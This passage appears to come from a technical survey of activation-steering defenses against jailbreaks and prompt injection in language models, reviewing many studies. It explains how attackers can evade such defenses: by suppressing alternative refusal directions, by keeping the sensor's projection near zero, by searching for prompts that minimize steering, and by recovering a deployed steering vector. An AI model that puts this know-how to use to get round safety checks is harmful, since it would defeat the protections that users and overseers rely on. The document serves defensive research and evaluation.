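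Steering may do its damage by pushing activations outside the range in which the model works well, which would harm the output from the first steered token. This explanation fits the available data better than instability, in which small errors grow from token to token. When the software steered a random 20%, 50% and 80% of tokens, perplexity was 25.6, 30.2 and 39.9. A straight line from no steering to full steering would give 26.6, 32.1 and 37.6. The damage grows steadily, without the sudden jump expected at a stability limit.

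In these experiments, the text still got worse when each steered activation was rescaled to its original norm, so the displacement is not only a change in norm. More random sampling had inconsistent effects on degeneration in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025). *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes steering that starts strong and fades as the answer proceeds, which would limit displacement but leave the end of a long answer almost unprotected.

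Repetition may be partly self-sustaining. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition becomes more likely, so even a temporary displacement of the activations could start a cycle that continues on its own. A developer could separate the two effects by turning the steering off midway through an answer that has started to repeat. The text should recover within a few tokens if displacement is the only cause, and keep repeating if the cycle sustains itself.

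## What a linear model of refusal leaves out

A push that leaves the text fluent can still fail to produce a refusal. Most of the defenses described so far treat the tendency to refuse as a single score w·h, which a push of λv raises by λ(w·v) on every input. Real language models depart from this linear model in ways that control engineers would call unmodeled dynamics. Each departure can cause a push to fail, or to make refusal less likely, for a different reason.

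### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions instead of averaging activations. They wanted vectors with two properties. Adding more of the vector should make the model more likely to refuse, and removing it should make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behavior on harmless ones. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found up to five perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b₅ whose combinations

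r = c₁b₁ + … + c₅b₅, with no c below zero

also control refusal. Geometers call such a set of combinations a cone. The higher-dimensional cones were less dependable, especially in small models, where more of the 256 directions sampled from each cone had only weak effects.

A cone of refusal directions makes it harder for a defense to measure when to steer than to do the steering. Adding almost any direction from the cone makes the model refuse, so a defense can choose one and push along it. But a defense that measures only one direction can miss a jailbreak that acts on another. Suppose the model refuses when r₁ + r₂ is at least 4, where r₁ and r₂ are readings along two refusal directions, and a plainly worded harmful request has readings of 3 and 3. A jailbreak that lowers only r₂, to 0, reduces the sum to 3, so the model answers. A defense that steers only when r₁ is below 2 does nothing,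 although a push of 1 along either direction would have restored the refusal.

Inputs can change a model's activations along these extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient access to the model to optimize inputs that suppress a refusal direction independent of the difference in means, and 36% of the attacks succeeded. They also optimized the same inputs for a compliant answer, so suppressing the direction may not account for all of the successes.

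Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers. A push that leaves a defense's reading unchanged at one layer may therefore change it a few layers later. They then looked for directions that do not affect each other at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it further than removing the difference-in-means direction did. They caution that they fitted all the directions to the same target answers, so the directions may not capture fully distinct mechanisms.

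### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model can also represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate recognizing harm from refusing by switching off the attention heads that refusal depends on. (Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer.) With those heads off, the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a harmfulness direction. The refusal direction comes from what the heads add to the activations on harmful prompts beyond what they add on harmless ones.

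The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and about as unrelated as two random vectors in deep layers. The early opposition could mislead a feedback defense that uses the harmfulness reading to decide how hard to push toward refusal. Each unit of push would lower the reading by about 0.9, so the defense would then push less even though the request had not changed.

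Wu and colleagues steered three models along each direction in turn. They used harmless prompts from the Alpaca and Guanaco datasets for the refusal direction, and 100 ambiguous but innocent prompts for the harmfulness direction.

| Model | Refusal push: Alpaca prompts refused | Refusal push: Guanaco prompts refused | Harmfulness push: ambiguous prompts read as harmful | Refused, as a share of those read as harmful |
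|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 64% | 42% (4% without push) | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 6% | 74% (27% without push) | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 28% | 96% (8% without push) | 93.8% |

Without steering, none of the models refused any Alpaca or Guanaco prompts. The refusal push worked best in Llama, where the harmfulness push rarely led to refusal, and the other two models showed the opposite pattern. In Llama, the harmfulness push mostly produced darker content with a warning. A defense that strengthened Llama's recognition of harm could therefore make its answers worse.

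The steering rule that Wu and colleagues describe is itself a feedback controller. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier with weights w and offset b, and calculates the strength that moves the probe's reading to a target in one step:

α = (target − w·x − b)/|w|²

Here x is the activation measured from a reference point. When this rule was used to steer models toward refusal, the reading reached its target in every model, but the share of Alpaca prompts refused ranged from 18% to 96%.

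A refusal push can still protect Qwen despite these numbers. AdaSteer, which pushes along a refusal direction, stopped 92% of jailbreaks on the same model. The results probably differ because the jailbreaks contained something harmful for the model to detect, whereas on harmless prompts the push had to produce the refusal alone.

In another test, Wu and colleagues switched off the refusal heads and amplified harmfulness by factors of up to 20. The text became more toxic, and the model never refused. This is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears, because they had selected those heads for their role in refusal.

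### Effects on later tokens

A linear model of one activation also leaves out attention, through which steering one token affects later ones. In the A-LQR experiments on Gemma 2 9B, for example, steering every position produced far more harmful answers than steering only the final token.

Two groups measured how the effect of steering changes over the course of an answer, and their results seem to conflict. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added a random vector before every generated token. The model's next-token probabilities moved steadily further from those of the unsteered model, and attacks succeeded more often in longer answers. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that the difference was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off.

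The results probably differ because Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models on the same prewritten answers, while Gu and colleagues let each model write its own. The effect does not build up when the text is fixed, so most of the accumulation probably comes from the changed words rather than from attention to steered activations. The two groups used different vectors and models, however, so the comparison is only suggestive. If this explanation holds, a defense has the most influence over the opening words, and less if it starts only after the answer turns harmful.

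The model may also counteract the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and found that the models sometimes stopped, wrote that something was wrong and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Llama 3.3 70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same tendency could interfere with beneficial steering. At 3.8%, it would rarely defeat a defense, but a controller that steered harder in response would be working against self-correction that its design didn't account for.

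### Random pushes

If refusal depended only on w·h, adding a random vector to the activation h would hardly affect it. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with w. Even a random vector twice as long as the activation would typically change the component along w by only about 3% of the activation's length.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added a random vector to every token's activation at one layer in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The vector was 0.75 to 2 times as long as the average activation. They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. In the first version of the study, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the type of request. The conference version reports a lower range, 1–13%.

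The two versions also differ on vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into more interpretable features. The first version found that steering with these features, many of which represent harmless concepts, raised harmful compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than steering with random vectors. The later version describes the two kinds of vector as comparable.

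Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, tried random vectors at each layer in turn on 100 harmful requests. They tested 12 models, including these three:

| Model | Harmful answers without a push | At the most vulnerable layer | At one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
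| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |

In the last column, the attacker gets one attempt per layer, or about 32 per request on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the middle column is a fairer measure of a single push. The middle column's figure still depends on the direction of the push. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 56% and 65% with two other random seeds, and 82% with vectors chosen by gradient.

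Gu and colleagues describe the perturbations as minor, but their scaling makes each random vector as long as the activation it disturbs. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length turns an activation by 45 degrees, and adding one twice as long turns it by 63. Both studies therefore test large displacements, which someone who can only send prompts cannot add directly. However, *Steering in the Shadows* (Xu, Abaimov and colleagues, 2025) reports a region of the residual stream where small perturbations grow as the model generates text, if they point in the right direction.

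When a defense steers a model, the off-target part of the push may itself do harm. The risk also depends on the layer. Korznikov and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3 8B were the most sensitive, and Gu and colleagues found that the most vulnerable layer can change after robustness training. The old steering layers may therefore no longer be the best ones after a developer retrains the model.

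### Steering for other purposes

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, and the vectors they use can overlap with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied constant vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The large changes occurred when they combined steering with one of two simple, fixed jailbreaks. On plainly worded harmful requests, the rate usually changed by less than 15 points.

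A vector's overlap with the refusal direction, measured by cosine similarity, predicted its effect well. Under one of the jailbreaks, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in effect between vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen 2.5 3B. The reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model.

Removing the overlap with the refusal direction reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The same correction worked much better on the poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, whose attacker deliberately added a component along that direction. Ordinary vectors have no such added component, and their effect on refusal seems to be spread more widely.

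Li and colleagues suggest that the repaired vectors still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers recreate the component that the repair removed. Experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues make both explanations plausible. In either case, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction can be a good warning sign without being the main cause of the damage.

Xiong and colleagues studied two kinds of steering that a developer might use to make a model more useful. Compliance steering adds a constant vector that makes the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. JSON steering makes it write in JSON, a structured data format, and sets its strength from the current activation:

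h' = h + (z − h·u)u

Here u is a vector of length 1, and z is the average reading along u for prompts that ask for JSON. The rule is a proportional controller with a gain of 1. It moves the reading exactly to z but does not limit side effects in other directions.

On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, compliance steering raised the attack success rate in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. JSON steering raised it in Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Both kinds of steering also helped attackers who revise their prompts after seeing the steered model's replies. Against Llama 2 7B, one such attack succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two other attacks also succeeded more often with steering, but they were tested on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two requests.

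The JSON result matters most here because it comes from an input-dependent rule. Xiong and colleagues explain it with the linear model: if a language model refuses when w·h is high enough, any push with a negative component along w makes refusal less likely. As evidence, they show that steering moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a boundary in a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the activations. This explanation is much less well established than the increase in attack success, because t-SNE distorts distances and the share was almost the same for both kinds of steering, even though compliance steering did more damage.

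If a company used JSON steering together with a safety defense, both would act on the same activations. The JSON steering could change the harmfulness score that the defense uses, so a developer should fit and test the two together. In a preliminary experiment, Xiong and colleagues reduced the damage from compliance steering by including harmful prompts in the data used to compute the steering vector.

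### Reworded inputs

The experiments above change the steering and leave the request alone, but an attacker on a hosted model can change only the request. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, studied a situation closer to this. They steered five models of 1.5 to 30 billion parameters toward six personas, such as conscientiousness, and tested them with yes-or-no questions. An automated search then made small changes to the wording, meant to preserve the meaning, until the steered model favored the wrong answer. The search used the model's answer probabilities, which many hosted services do not reveal.

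The most telling measure is the share of questions on which steering moves the answer in the intended direction. In the worst case, a vector for self-improvement in Qwen3 14B, rewording the questions reduced this share from 74% to 10%. On most of the reworded questions, steering no longer helped or had the opposite effect. Input-dependent steering did not consistently prevent this drop. With ODESteer, which learns a barrier function somewhat like BarrierSteer's, the share fell from 73% to 24% for conscientiousness in the same model.

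Several of the other results are less alarming than they look:

- The model's confidence in the intended answer fell to around 25% or below after the attack. The search stopped only when confidence dropped below 30%, so this figure mostly reflects the stopping rule.
- Any decrease in the effect of steering counts as a loss of strength, so changes with no systematic effect would produce losses about half the time. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the reported rate for three personas was 50% to 70%.
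- Some vectors barely worked to begin with. In that same model, one method moved answers in the intended direction only half the time, both before and after rewording.

Le and Le also report that the steering layer recommended by an automatic selection method moved by up to 17 positions, though one of their tables lists an average shift of 20. These shifts came from rewording the examples used to fit the vectors, not the questions asked at run time. In the largest model, the recommended layer was sometimes more than 20 layers away from the true best layer even with the original wording, so part of the instability comes from the selection method.

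Ordinary rewording seems to be much less of a problem. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering stayed effective when the researchers paraphrased the instructions without trying to defeat it. Le and Le's results therefore apply mainly to deliberate attacks. Le and Le tested personas, not refusal, but a safety defense that steers along a fixed vector also depends on the steering having a similar effect however the user words the request.

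### Neglected dynamics or a poor direction?

The earlier prediction was that a feedback defense with a high gain would be less tolerant of effects its design leaves out, such as a push that has m times the expected effect. The experiments suggest that m varies widely between models and inputs. Where rewording reverses the effect of steering, m is negative and every positive gain makes the error worse. Similarly, the neglected stage in Rohrs's example turned a correction into a push in the wrong direction.

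That supports the prediction's premise but not its conclusion. Most of these studies used constant pushes, which have no feedback loop to become unstable. Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful compliance rises and then falls as the push gets stronger. The fall need not indicate a stability limit, because very strong pushes made the text incoherent and the automated judge counted incoherent answers as safe. *Steering at the Source* (2026) also reports that text quickly loses coherence when the push is too strong or its direction is unlike the model's normal activations, and that standard measures such as MMLU and perplexity often miss this.

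A poor direction could explain part of the damage. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction from the model, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell 40% less on average with their gradient-fitted directions than with the difference in means, and the gradient-fitted directions gave a better trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A method can also choose wrongly between two opposite directions. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier that chooses the direction of persona steering for each input was wrong in 3.4% of tests.

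Distribution shift is another possible explanation, since a vector fitted on one kind of text may have a different effect on another. Either explanation fits AdaSteer's odd result on Gemma 2 9B, where the rejection push alone made the model stop fewer GCG attacks. Feedback instability doesn't fit that result, because AdaSteer sets its strength before it steers. JSON steering uses feedback, but instability isn't needed to explain its harm to refusal, since a push that hits its target exactly can still move the activation in a direction that matters for safety.

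A developer could tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the direction is poor, a better one should help at the same strength. If distribution shift is the cause, refitting on the new kind of text should help. If the loop is unstable, lowering the gain should stop the corrections from alternating.

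## Harmful inputs that the defense measures as harmless

None of those remedies helps if the defense measures a harmful request as harmless. A steering defense can respond to harmfulness only through a value it computes from the activations, usually a projection or a cosine.

### Observability

Control engineers call a system observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state, an idea that Rudolf Kalman formalized around 1960. (Persistent excitation, by contrast, concerns whether the data are enough to learn the system's parameters.) Suppose an activation deviates from normal by two components, p and q. A sensor reads only p, at every layer, and each layer changes the components as follows:

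new p = 0.9p + 0.3q

new q = 0.9q

If p = 0 and q = 1 at the start, the first reading is 0 and the second is 0.3. The system is observable even though no sensor measures q directly, because two readings y₁ and y₂ are enough to calculate q = (y₂ − 0.9y₁)/0.3. If the coefficient 0.3 were zero, every reading would be zero however large q was, and no choice of gain would make a controller respond to q. If the coefficient were 0.003, q would be observable in theory, but ordinary differences between prompts would be much larger than its effect on the readings.

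A defense could read one number at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. In a linear model, those 32 readings would determine at most 32 of the 4,096 dimensions of the first layer's activation. That can be enough if the readings capture the part of the activation that determines whether the answer will be harmful, but an attacker will look for ways to change that part without changing the readings.

### A three-dimensional example

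AlphaSteer's push depends only on the part of an activation that lies in directions where benign prompts have almost no component. Take a model with three-dimensional activations, in which benign prompts vary along the first two axes and always have a third component of zero. Suppose the malicious prompts in the fitting data all have a third component of 4. Without the penalty on large matrices, the equations of Sheng and colleagues then give

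push = λ(h₃/4)r

where h₃ is the third component and r is the refusal vector. With λ = 1, four inputs get these pushes:

| Input | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | (5, 2, 0) | none |
| Malicious prompt like those in the fitting data | (3, 1, 4) | r |
| Disguised malicious prompt | (3, 1, 0.4) | 0.1r |
| Malicious prompt unlike any in the fitting data | (60, −40, 0) | none |

The disguised prompt has a tenth of the usual third component, so it gets a tenth of the push. If the model needs at least half of r to refuse, it will answer. Raising λ to 10 would give the disguised prompt the full push, but ordinary malicious prompts would then get 10r, which might make the model's text incoherent. Benign prompts would also get a larger push, because real ones have small components in the directions that AlphaSteer treats as empty. One with a third component of 0.1 would get 0.25r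 instead of 0.025r.

No value of λ helps with the last input. It is very different from a benign prompt, but the rule does not depend on whether the first two components are normal. In a full-size model, the strength of AlphaSteer's steering at each steered layer depends on one number, u·h, computed from the activation. To avoid steering at that layer, an attacker only has to bring u·h close to zero, and the activation can vary freely in the other 4,095 dimensions.

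### The blindness argument

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, which Subhadip Mitra published in June 2026, makes a general argument of this kind. It covers any defense that decides whether to steer by comparing the activation at a single layer with a benign reference, such as a cone or a subspace. The argument has four steps:

- The defense steers only if the activation's alignment with the benign reference is below a threshold.
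- Some attacks produce activations that the defense evaluates as benign at that layer.
- The defense therefore does not steer on those attacks.
- Repeating the check at every token changes nothing for as long as the activations keep looking benign.

Mitra gives prefilling as an example of such an attack. In prefilling, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. In November 2026, Mitra added a note reporting errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's empirical results, including those on prefilling, unsupported. According to the note, the argument is theoretical and does not depend on the experiments.

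The published proof sketch bases its claim that some attacks look benign on an earlier proposition about prefilling, which rests on the experiments. Without those experiments, the claim is an assumption. The rest of the argument is nearly true by definition, since it states only that the defense does not steer activations in the region where it does not steer.

The sketch also combines two different failures. In one, the activation lies close to the benign reference, so the defense measures the input as harmless. In the other, the defense responds to the input, but the correction it has learned points the wrong way for that input. Better detection would not fix this second failure, but a better-fitted correction might.

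The same argument applies to defenses that read several layers. Any defense that leaves harmless requests alone has some combinations of readings for which it does not steer, even if it reads ten layers. Reading more layers can make these combinations fewer or harder for an input to produce, but cannot eliminate them.

When the defense measures a prompt as harmless, the defended model behaves exactly like the undefended one. An attacker therefore needs a prompt that the defense measures as harmless but that still gets a useful harmful answer from the undefended model.

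How hard it is to get a harmful prompt past the defense depends on what the sensor measures. If it measures the model's tendency to refuse, a prompt that lowers the reading also makes refusal less likely. If it measures how well the model has recognized a harmful request, lowering the reading may also impair the model's understanding of the request, and the answer may be useless. Wu and colleagues found that recognizing harm and refusing are largely separate in deep layers. That is a reason to base the sensor on recognition, although it doesn't show that such a sensor would be hard to fool.

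### Do disguised requests look harmless?

Goyal and Daumé (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They used five methods to steer models toward compliance rather than refusal, so that the models would refuse fewer harmless requests. To preserve the model's safety, four of the methods included harmful requests paired with refusals in their fitting data. The fifth made its steering vector perpendicular to a direction for genuine refusals.

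Goyal and Daumé then tested 100 harmful requests, both alone and preceded by each of 25 jailbreak prompts from a public collection. The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content. The ranges in the table cover the five methods.

| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change with steering | Jailbreaks, unsteered | Change with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
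| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

A developer who tested only plain requests would have seen little or no harm in most cases. The 35% to 55% loss of robustness that Goyal and Daumé report for Llama 3.1 8B is relative to its unsteered score of 0.55. The perpendicular vector did not prevent the loss, since it lowered that model's score under jailbreaks by 0.25.

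The proposed explanation for the losses rests on a plot of activations from layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B along the two directions in which they varied most. In the plot, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. This evidence is direct but thin, because it covers one layer of one model and two of 3,584 dimensions. Groups that overlap in such a plot can be far apart in the other dimensions.

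The drop in safety is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. Four of the five methods add the same vector to every prompt, so they make no measurement that a jailbreak could distort. Jailbroken requests may start closer to the point at which the model complies, in which case adding the same vector will move more of them past that point.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It uses sparse autoencoder features to compare a model's activations on the words of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 25 highest-ranked features were all weaker inside the jailbreak, and 19 of them were inactive on every jailbroken example in the fitting data. A defense that steered only when those 19 features were active would have missed all of these jailbreaks.

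It is unclear what the features represent. Automatically generated descriptions of the top 25 include free speech law, musicians and health-conscious drinks. Assogba and colleagues caution against treating individual features as explanations of the model's behavior.

Other evidence suggests that many jailbreaks stand out from harmless prompts. In AdaSteer's measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, most kinds of jailbreak lay further from refusal than harmless prompts did. *Between the Bars* (2024) found that jailbreaks optimized with gradients are far outside the model's normal range of inputs, even compared with prompts of very similar meaning. Unsupervised methods could separate the two groups by their activations.

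A defense that checks for unfamiliar activations might therefore catch such attacks, while one that measures activations along a single direction could miss them, as in the example of (60, −40, 0). But standard jailbreaks aren't designed to keep that measurement low, so they don't show what activations an attack designed to do so would produce.

### Reading more layers, or reading the answer

The observability example shows why measuring at more layers can help. If a layer rotates part of a hidden component toward the measured direction, that part shows up in the next reading. Fernando and Guitchounts found that real layers rotate activations considerably, so this is plausible. The attacker also has to find a single text that measures as harmless in every reading.

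Adding sensors increases false alarms. If each of ten sensors wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, a defense that steers whenever any sensor flags a prompt will steer on 9.6% of harmless prompts. Readings from neighboring layers are probably correlated, which would reduce both the false alarms and the benefit of adding sensors.

AdaSteer, AlphaSteer and activation capping read two or more layers, but their main tests don't include adaptive attacks, so they don't show how much harder the extra layers make it to evade the defense.

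The reason to measure during the answer is that an attacker can reword a request in many ways, but a useful harmful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* proposes a classifier that reads the first few generated tokens and halts the answer if it detects a problem. Mitra tested the classifier against attackers who took it into account, but those results are among the ones withdrawn in the November note. The classifier also cannot detect harmful content that appears only after the opening tokens.

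ASTRA and BarrierSteer check every generated token, yet adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time on the most vulnerable model tested with each defense. Checking the whole answer evidently doesn't guarantee that the defense will detect the harm, or that the steering will be sufficient when it does.

Assogba and colleagues tested the same choice, whether to check the prompt or the answer, with OpenAI's Moderation API, an outside filter that classifies text instead of activations. They ran both tests on four models. Their safety score is one minus a grade from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful the answer is.

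| Attacks | No filter | Filter reads the prompt | Filter reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 standard jailbreaks | 0.53–0.68 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.72–0.80 |
| PAIR | 0.17–0.22 | 0.36–0.39 | 0.36–0.43 |

Filtering the answer worked slightly worse on the standard jailbreaks and slightly better on average against PAIR, but PAIR still largely succeeded either way. The filter's accuracy seems to have mattered more than its place in the process, though a sensor that reads activations might behave differently.

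### Steering without a sensor

Assogba and colleagues used their feature comparison to build a defense called CC-Delta. They fitted it on 2,020 pairs of prompts, each a harmful request and the same request inside one of five fixed jailbreak templates. For each pair, they averaged every feature over the words of the request and subtracted the jailbroken average from the plain one. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because these changes probably reflect the templates' general style. Of the rest, they kept those with a statistically consistent shift and ranked them by the median shift divided by its standard deviation.

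While the model runs, CC-Delta adds the average shift back to the top-ranked features. Because the step from features back to activations is linear apart from a constant, the whole operation reduces to

h' = h + v

where v is the same for every token and every prompt. CC-Delta takes no measurement at run time, so a jailbreak has no sensor to fool. In return, harmless prompts get the full push as well.

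The table shows the best safety scores against PAIR when Assogba and colleagues limited the loss on each of three measures: general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The last column is for an ordinary steering vector at the same layer, fitted on the same kind of pairs.

| Model | No defense | CC-Delta, loss up to 10 points | CC-Delta, up to 25 | CC-Delta, up to 50 | Ordinary vector, up to 25 |
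|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.28 |

Choosing features carefully helps, since CC-Delta beat the ordinary vector in every model at the same limit. But none of the four models achieved strong protection with losses of at most 10 points, and their scores all stayed below 0.4. As safety rose, instruction following generally declined most, while general knowledge declined little.

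Assogba and colleagues call PAIR an adaptive attack because it revises its prompts up to 20 times in response to the target model's replies. They do not specify whether those replies came from the steered model or the original. If they came from the original, the experiment tested whether prompts developed against that model also work on the steered one. Even if they came from the steered model, PAIR is a limited form of adaptive attack because it uses no information about how the defense works.

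### Training on simulated jailbreaks

A developer can fit the sensor on a wider range of harmful activations instead of removing it. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the model itself in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They argue that different attacks work in the same way, by removing the refusal feature from the activations, and they simulated this removal while fine-tuning the model.

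In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a steering defense on simulated jailbroken activations. They create these by taking the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses and moving them along directions found without any examples of jailbreaks. The defense learns a function of the activation and steers along that function's gradient, so both the strength and the direction of the push vary with the input. Training alternates between finding simulated jailbreaks that challenge the current defense and adjusting the defense to push them toward refusal while leaving benign activations unchanged. Across three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%.

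In the three-dimensional example, this training might add malicious activations such as (3, 1, 0.4) and (60, −40, 0) to the fitting data, and a curved rule could then steer both at full strength. The rule could not distinguish a jailbreak from a benign prompt with exactly the same activation. The simulation may also miss activations that real text can produce, or waste training on ones that no text can produce.

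The six families were standard attacks, but an online summary of *Steering Beyond the Support* also lists two adaptive tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores measure how harmful the answers are on a scale from 0 to 100, not how often attacks succeed. The undefended model scored 63, and the defended model scored 7 under standard attacks. The defended model's score rose to 13 when the attacker used gradients to optimize prompts against it, and to 16 when the attacker also searched for prompts that would minimize the defense's steering.

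That last test turns the blindness argument into an attack, and it provides the most direct evidence on whether effective jailbreaks can reach the region where a defense does little. If the second-hand figures are right, the attacker got somewhat closer to that region, but the attack lost most of its effect. The test tried only one search method on one model, so a stronger search might still find jailbreaks that reach the region and remain effective.

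## Attacks optimized against the steered model

In the Mistral experiment, an attacker searched for prompts that minimized the defense's steering. Most tests of steering defenses instead use fixed attacks, which are prompts written or optimized before the defense existed.

### Why fixed attacks overstate robustness

Attacks developed against one model often fail on another even without a defense. In *CounterSteer* (September 2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tested a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent retrieves, such as an email or a web page. He replayed 2,018 attack texts that had succeeded in a public competition. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they succeeded in 128 of 2,052 trials without the defense and in none with it. This result is impressive, but it is evidence about only those 128 trials, since the other 1,924 failed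 even without the defense.

A developer can also fit a defense too closely to the attacks used in development. Russinovich compared two versions of CounterSteer. On development data, one kind of attack succeeded 6.3% of the time against the newer version and 12.6% against the older one. On unseen attacks, the newer version did worse, with attacks succeeding in 4 of 24 cases (16.7%), compared with 1 of 24 (4.2%) for the older version. These counts are small, but the newer version also did slightly worse on two other sets of unseen attacks.

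Two defenses can rank differently under fixed attacks than under adaptive ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning models to ignore injected instructions. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's activations, and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains its written output. On gpt-oss-20b, the fixed attacks in one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time against ACT and only 4.4% against BCT. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On another benchmark, these attackers succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% against BCT. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, both methods cut the success of fixed attacks to almost zero, but neither withstood the trained attacker.

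### What an adaptive test needs

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Shah and colleagues cite it as a reason to train attackers on the defended model itself, and Russinovich cites it for the warning that attackers with large budgets routinely break injection defenses. But if an adaptive attack is too weak to find a defense's flaws, its failure makes the defense look stronger than it is.

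Tests should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, including its vectors and settings, because secrecy offers little protection. Russinovich reran CounterSteer's published fitting recipe, as an attacker might, on the same fitting examples and got a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the deployed one. With a larger set of examples, the similarity was about 0.9.

An attacker who knows the defense can't necessarily edit the model's activations. In *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2026) let their attacker edit activations, which raised the average harmfulness score of models hardened against jailbreaks from 6% to 70%. Someone with such access could cancel AdaSteer's steering or any other, so the result has little bearing on attackers who can only send prompts.

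The attack also needs an objective that matches how the defended model fails. A gradient attack usually searches for text that makes one particular response more likely. In one test, Russinovich targeted a response in which the agent immediately calls a tool with the attacker's value in it. The attack failed, but Russinovich does not count this as evidence of robustness, because in all 306 successful attacks of that type the model had reasoned before calling the tool. A corrected version put the tool call after the model's own reasoning, and in 51 of 52 cases the search stalled before it came close to the objective.

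The search also has to be long enough. In a gradient attack on Qwen3 30B, 31 of 48 runs were still improving when their budget ran out, and Russinovich calls the result inconclusive. Repeated attempts matter for the same reason, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

Finally, the attack should work against the undefended model. The attackers that Shah and colleagues trained broke undefended models nearly 100% of the time, so the defense explains their failures against defended models. If an attack fails on most requests without the defense, a low success rate with it is much harder to interpret.

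### AlphaSteer's white-box test

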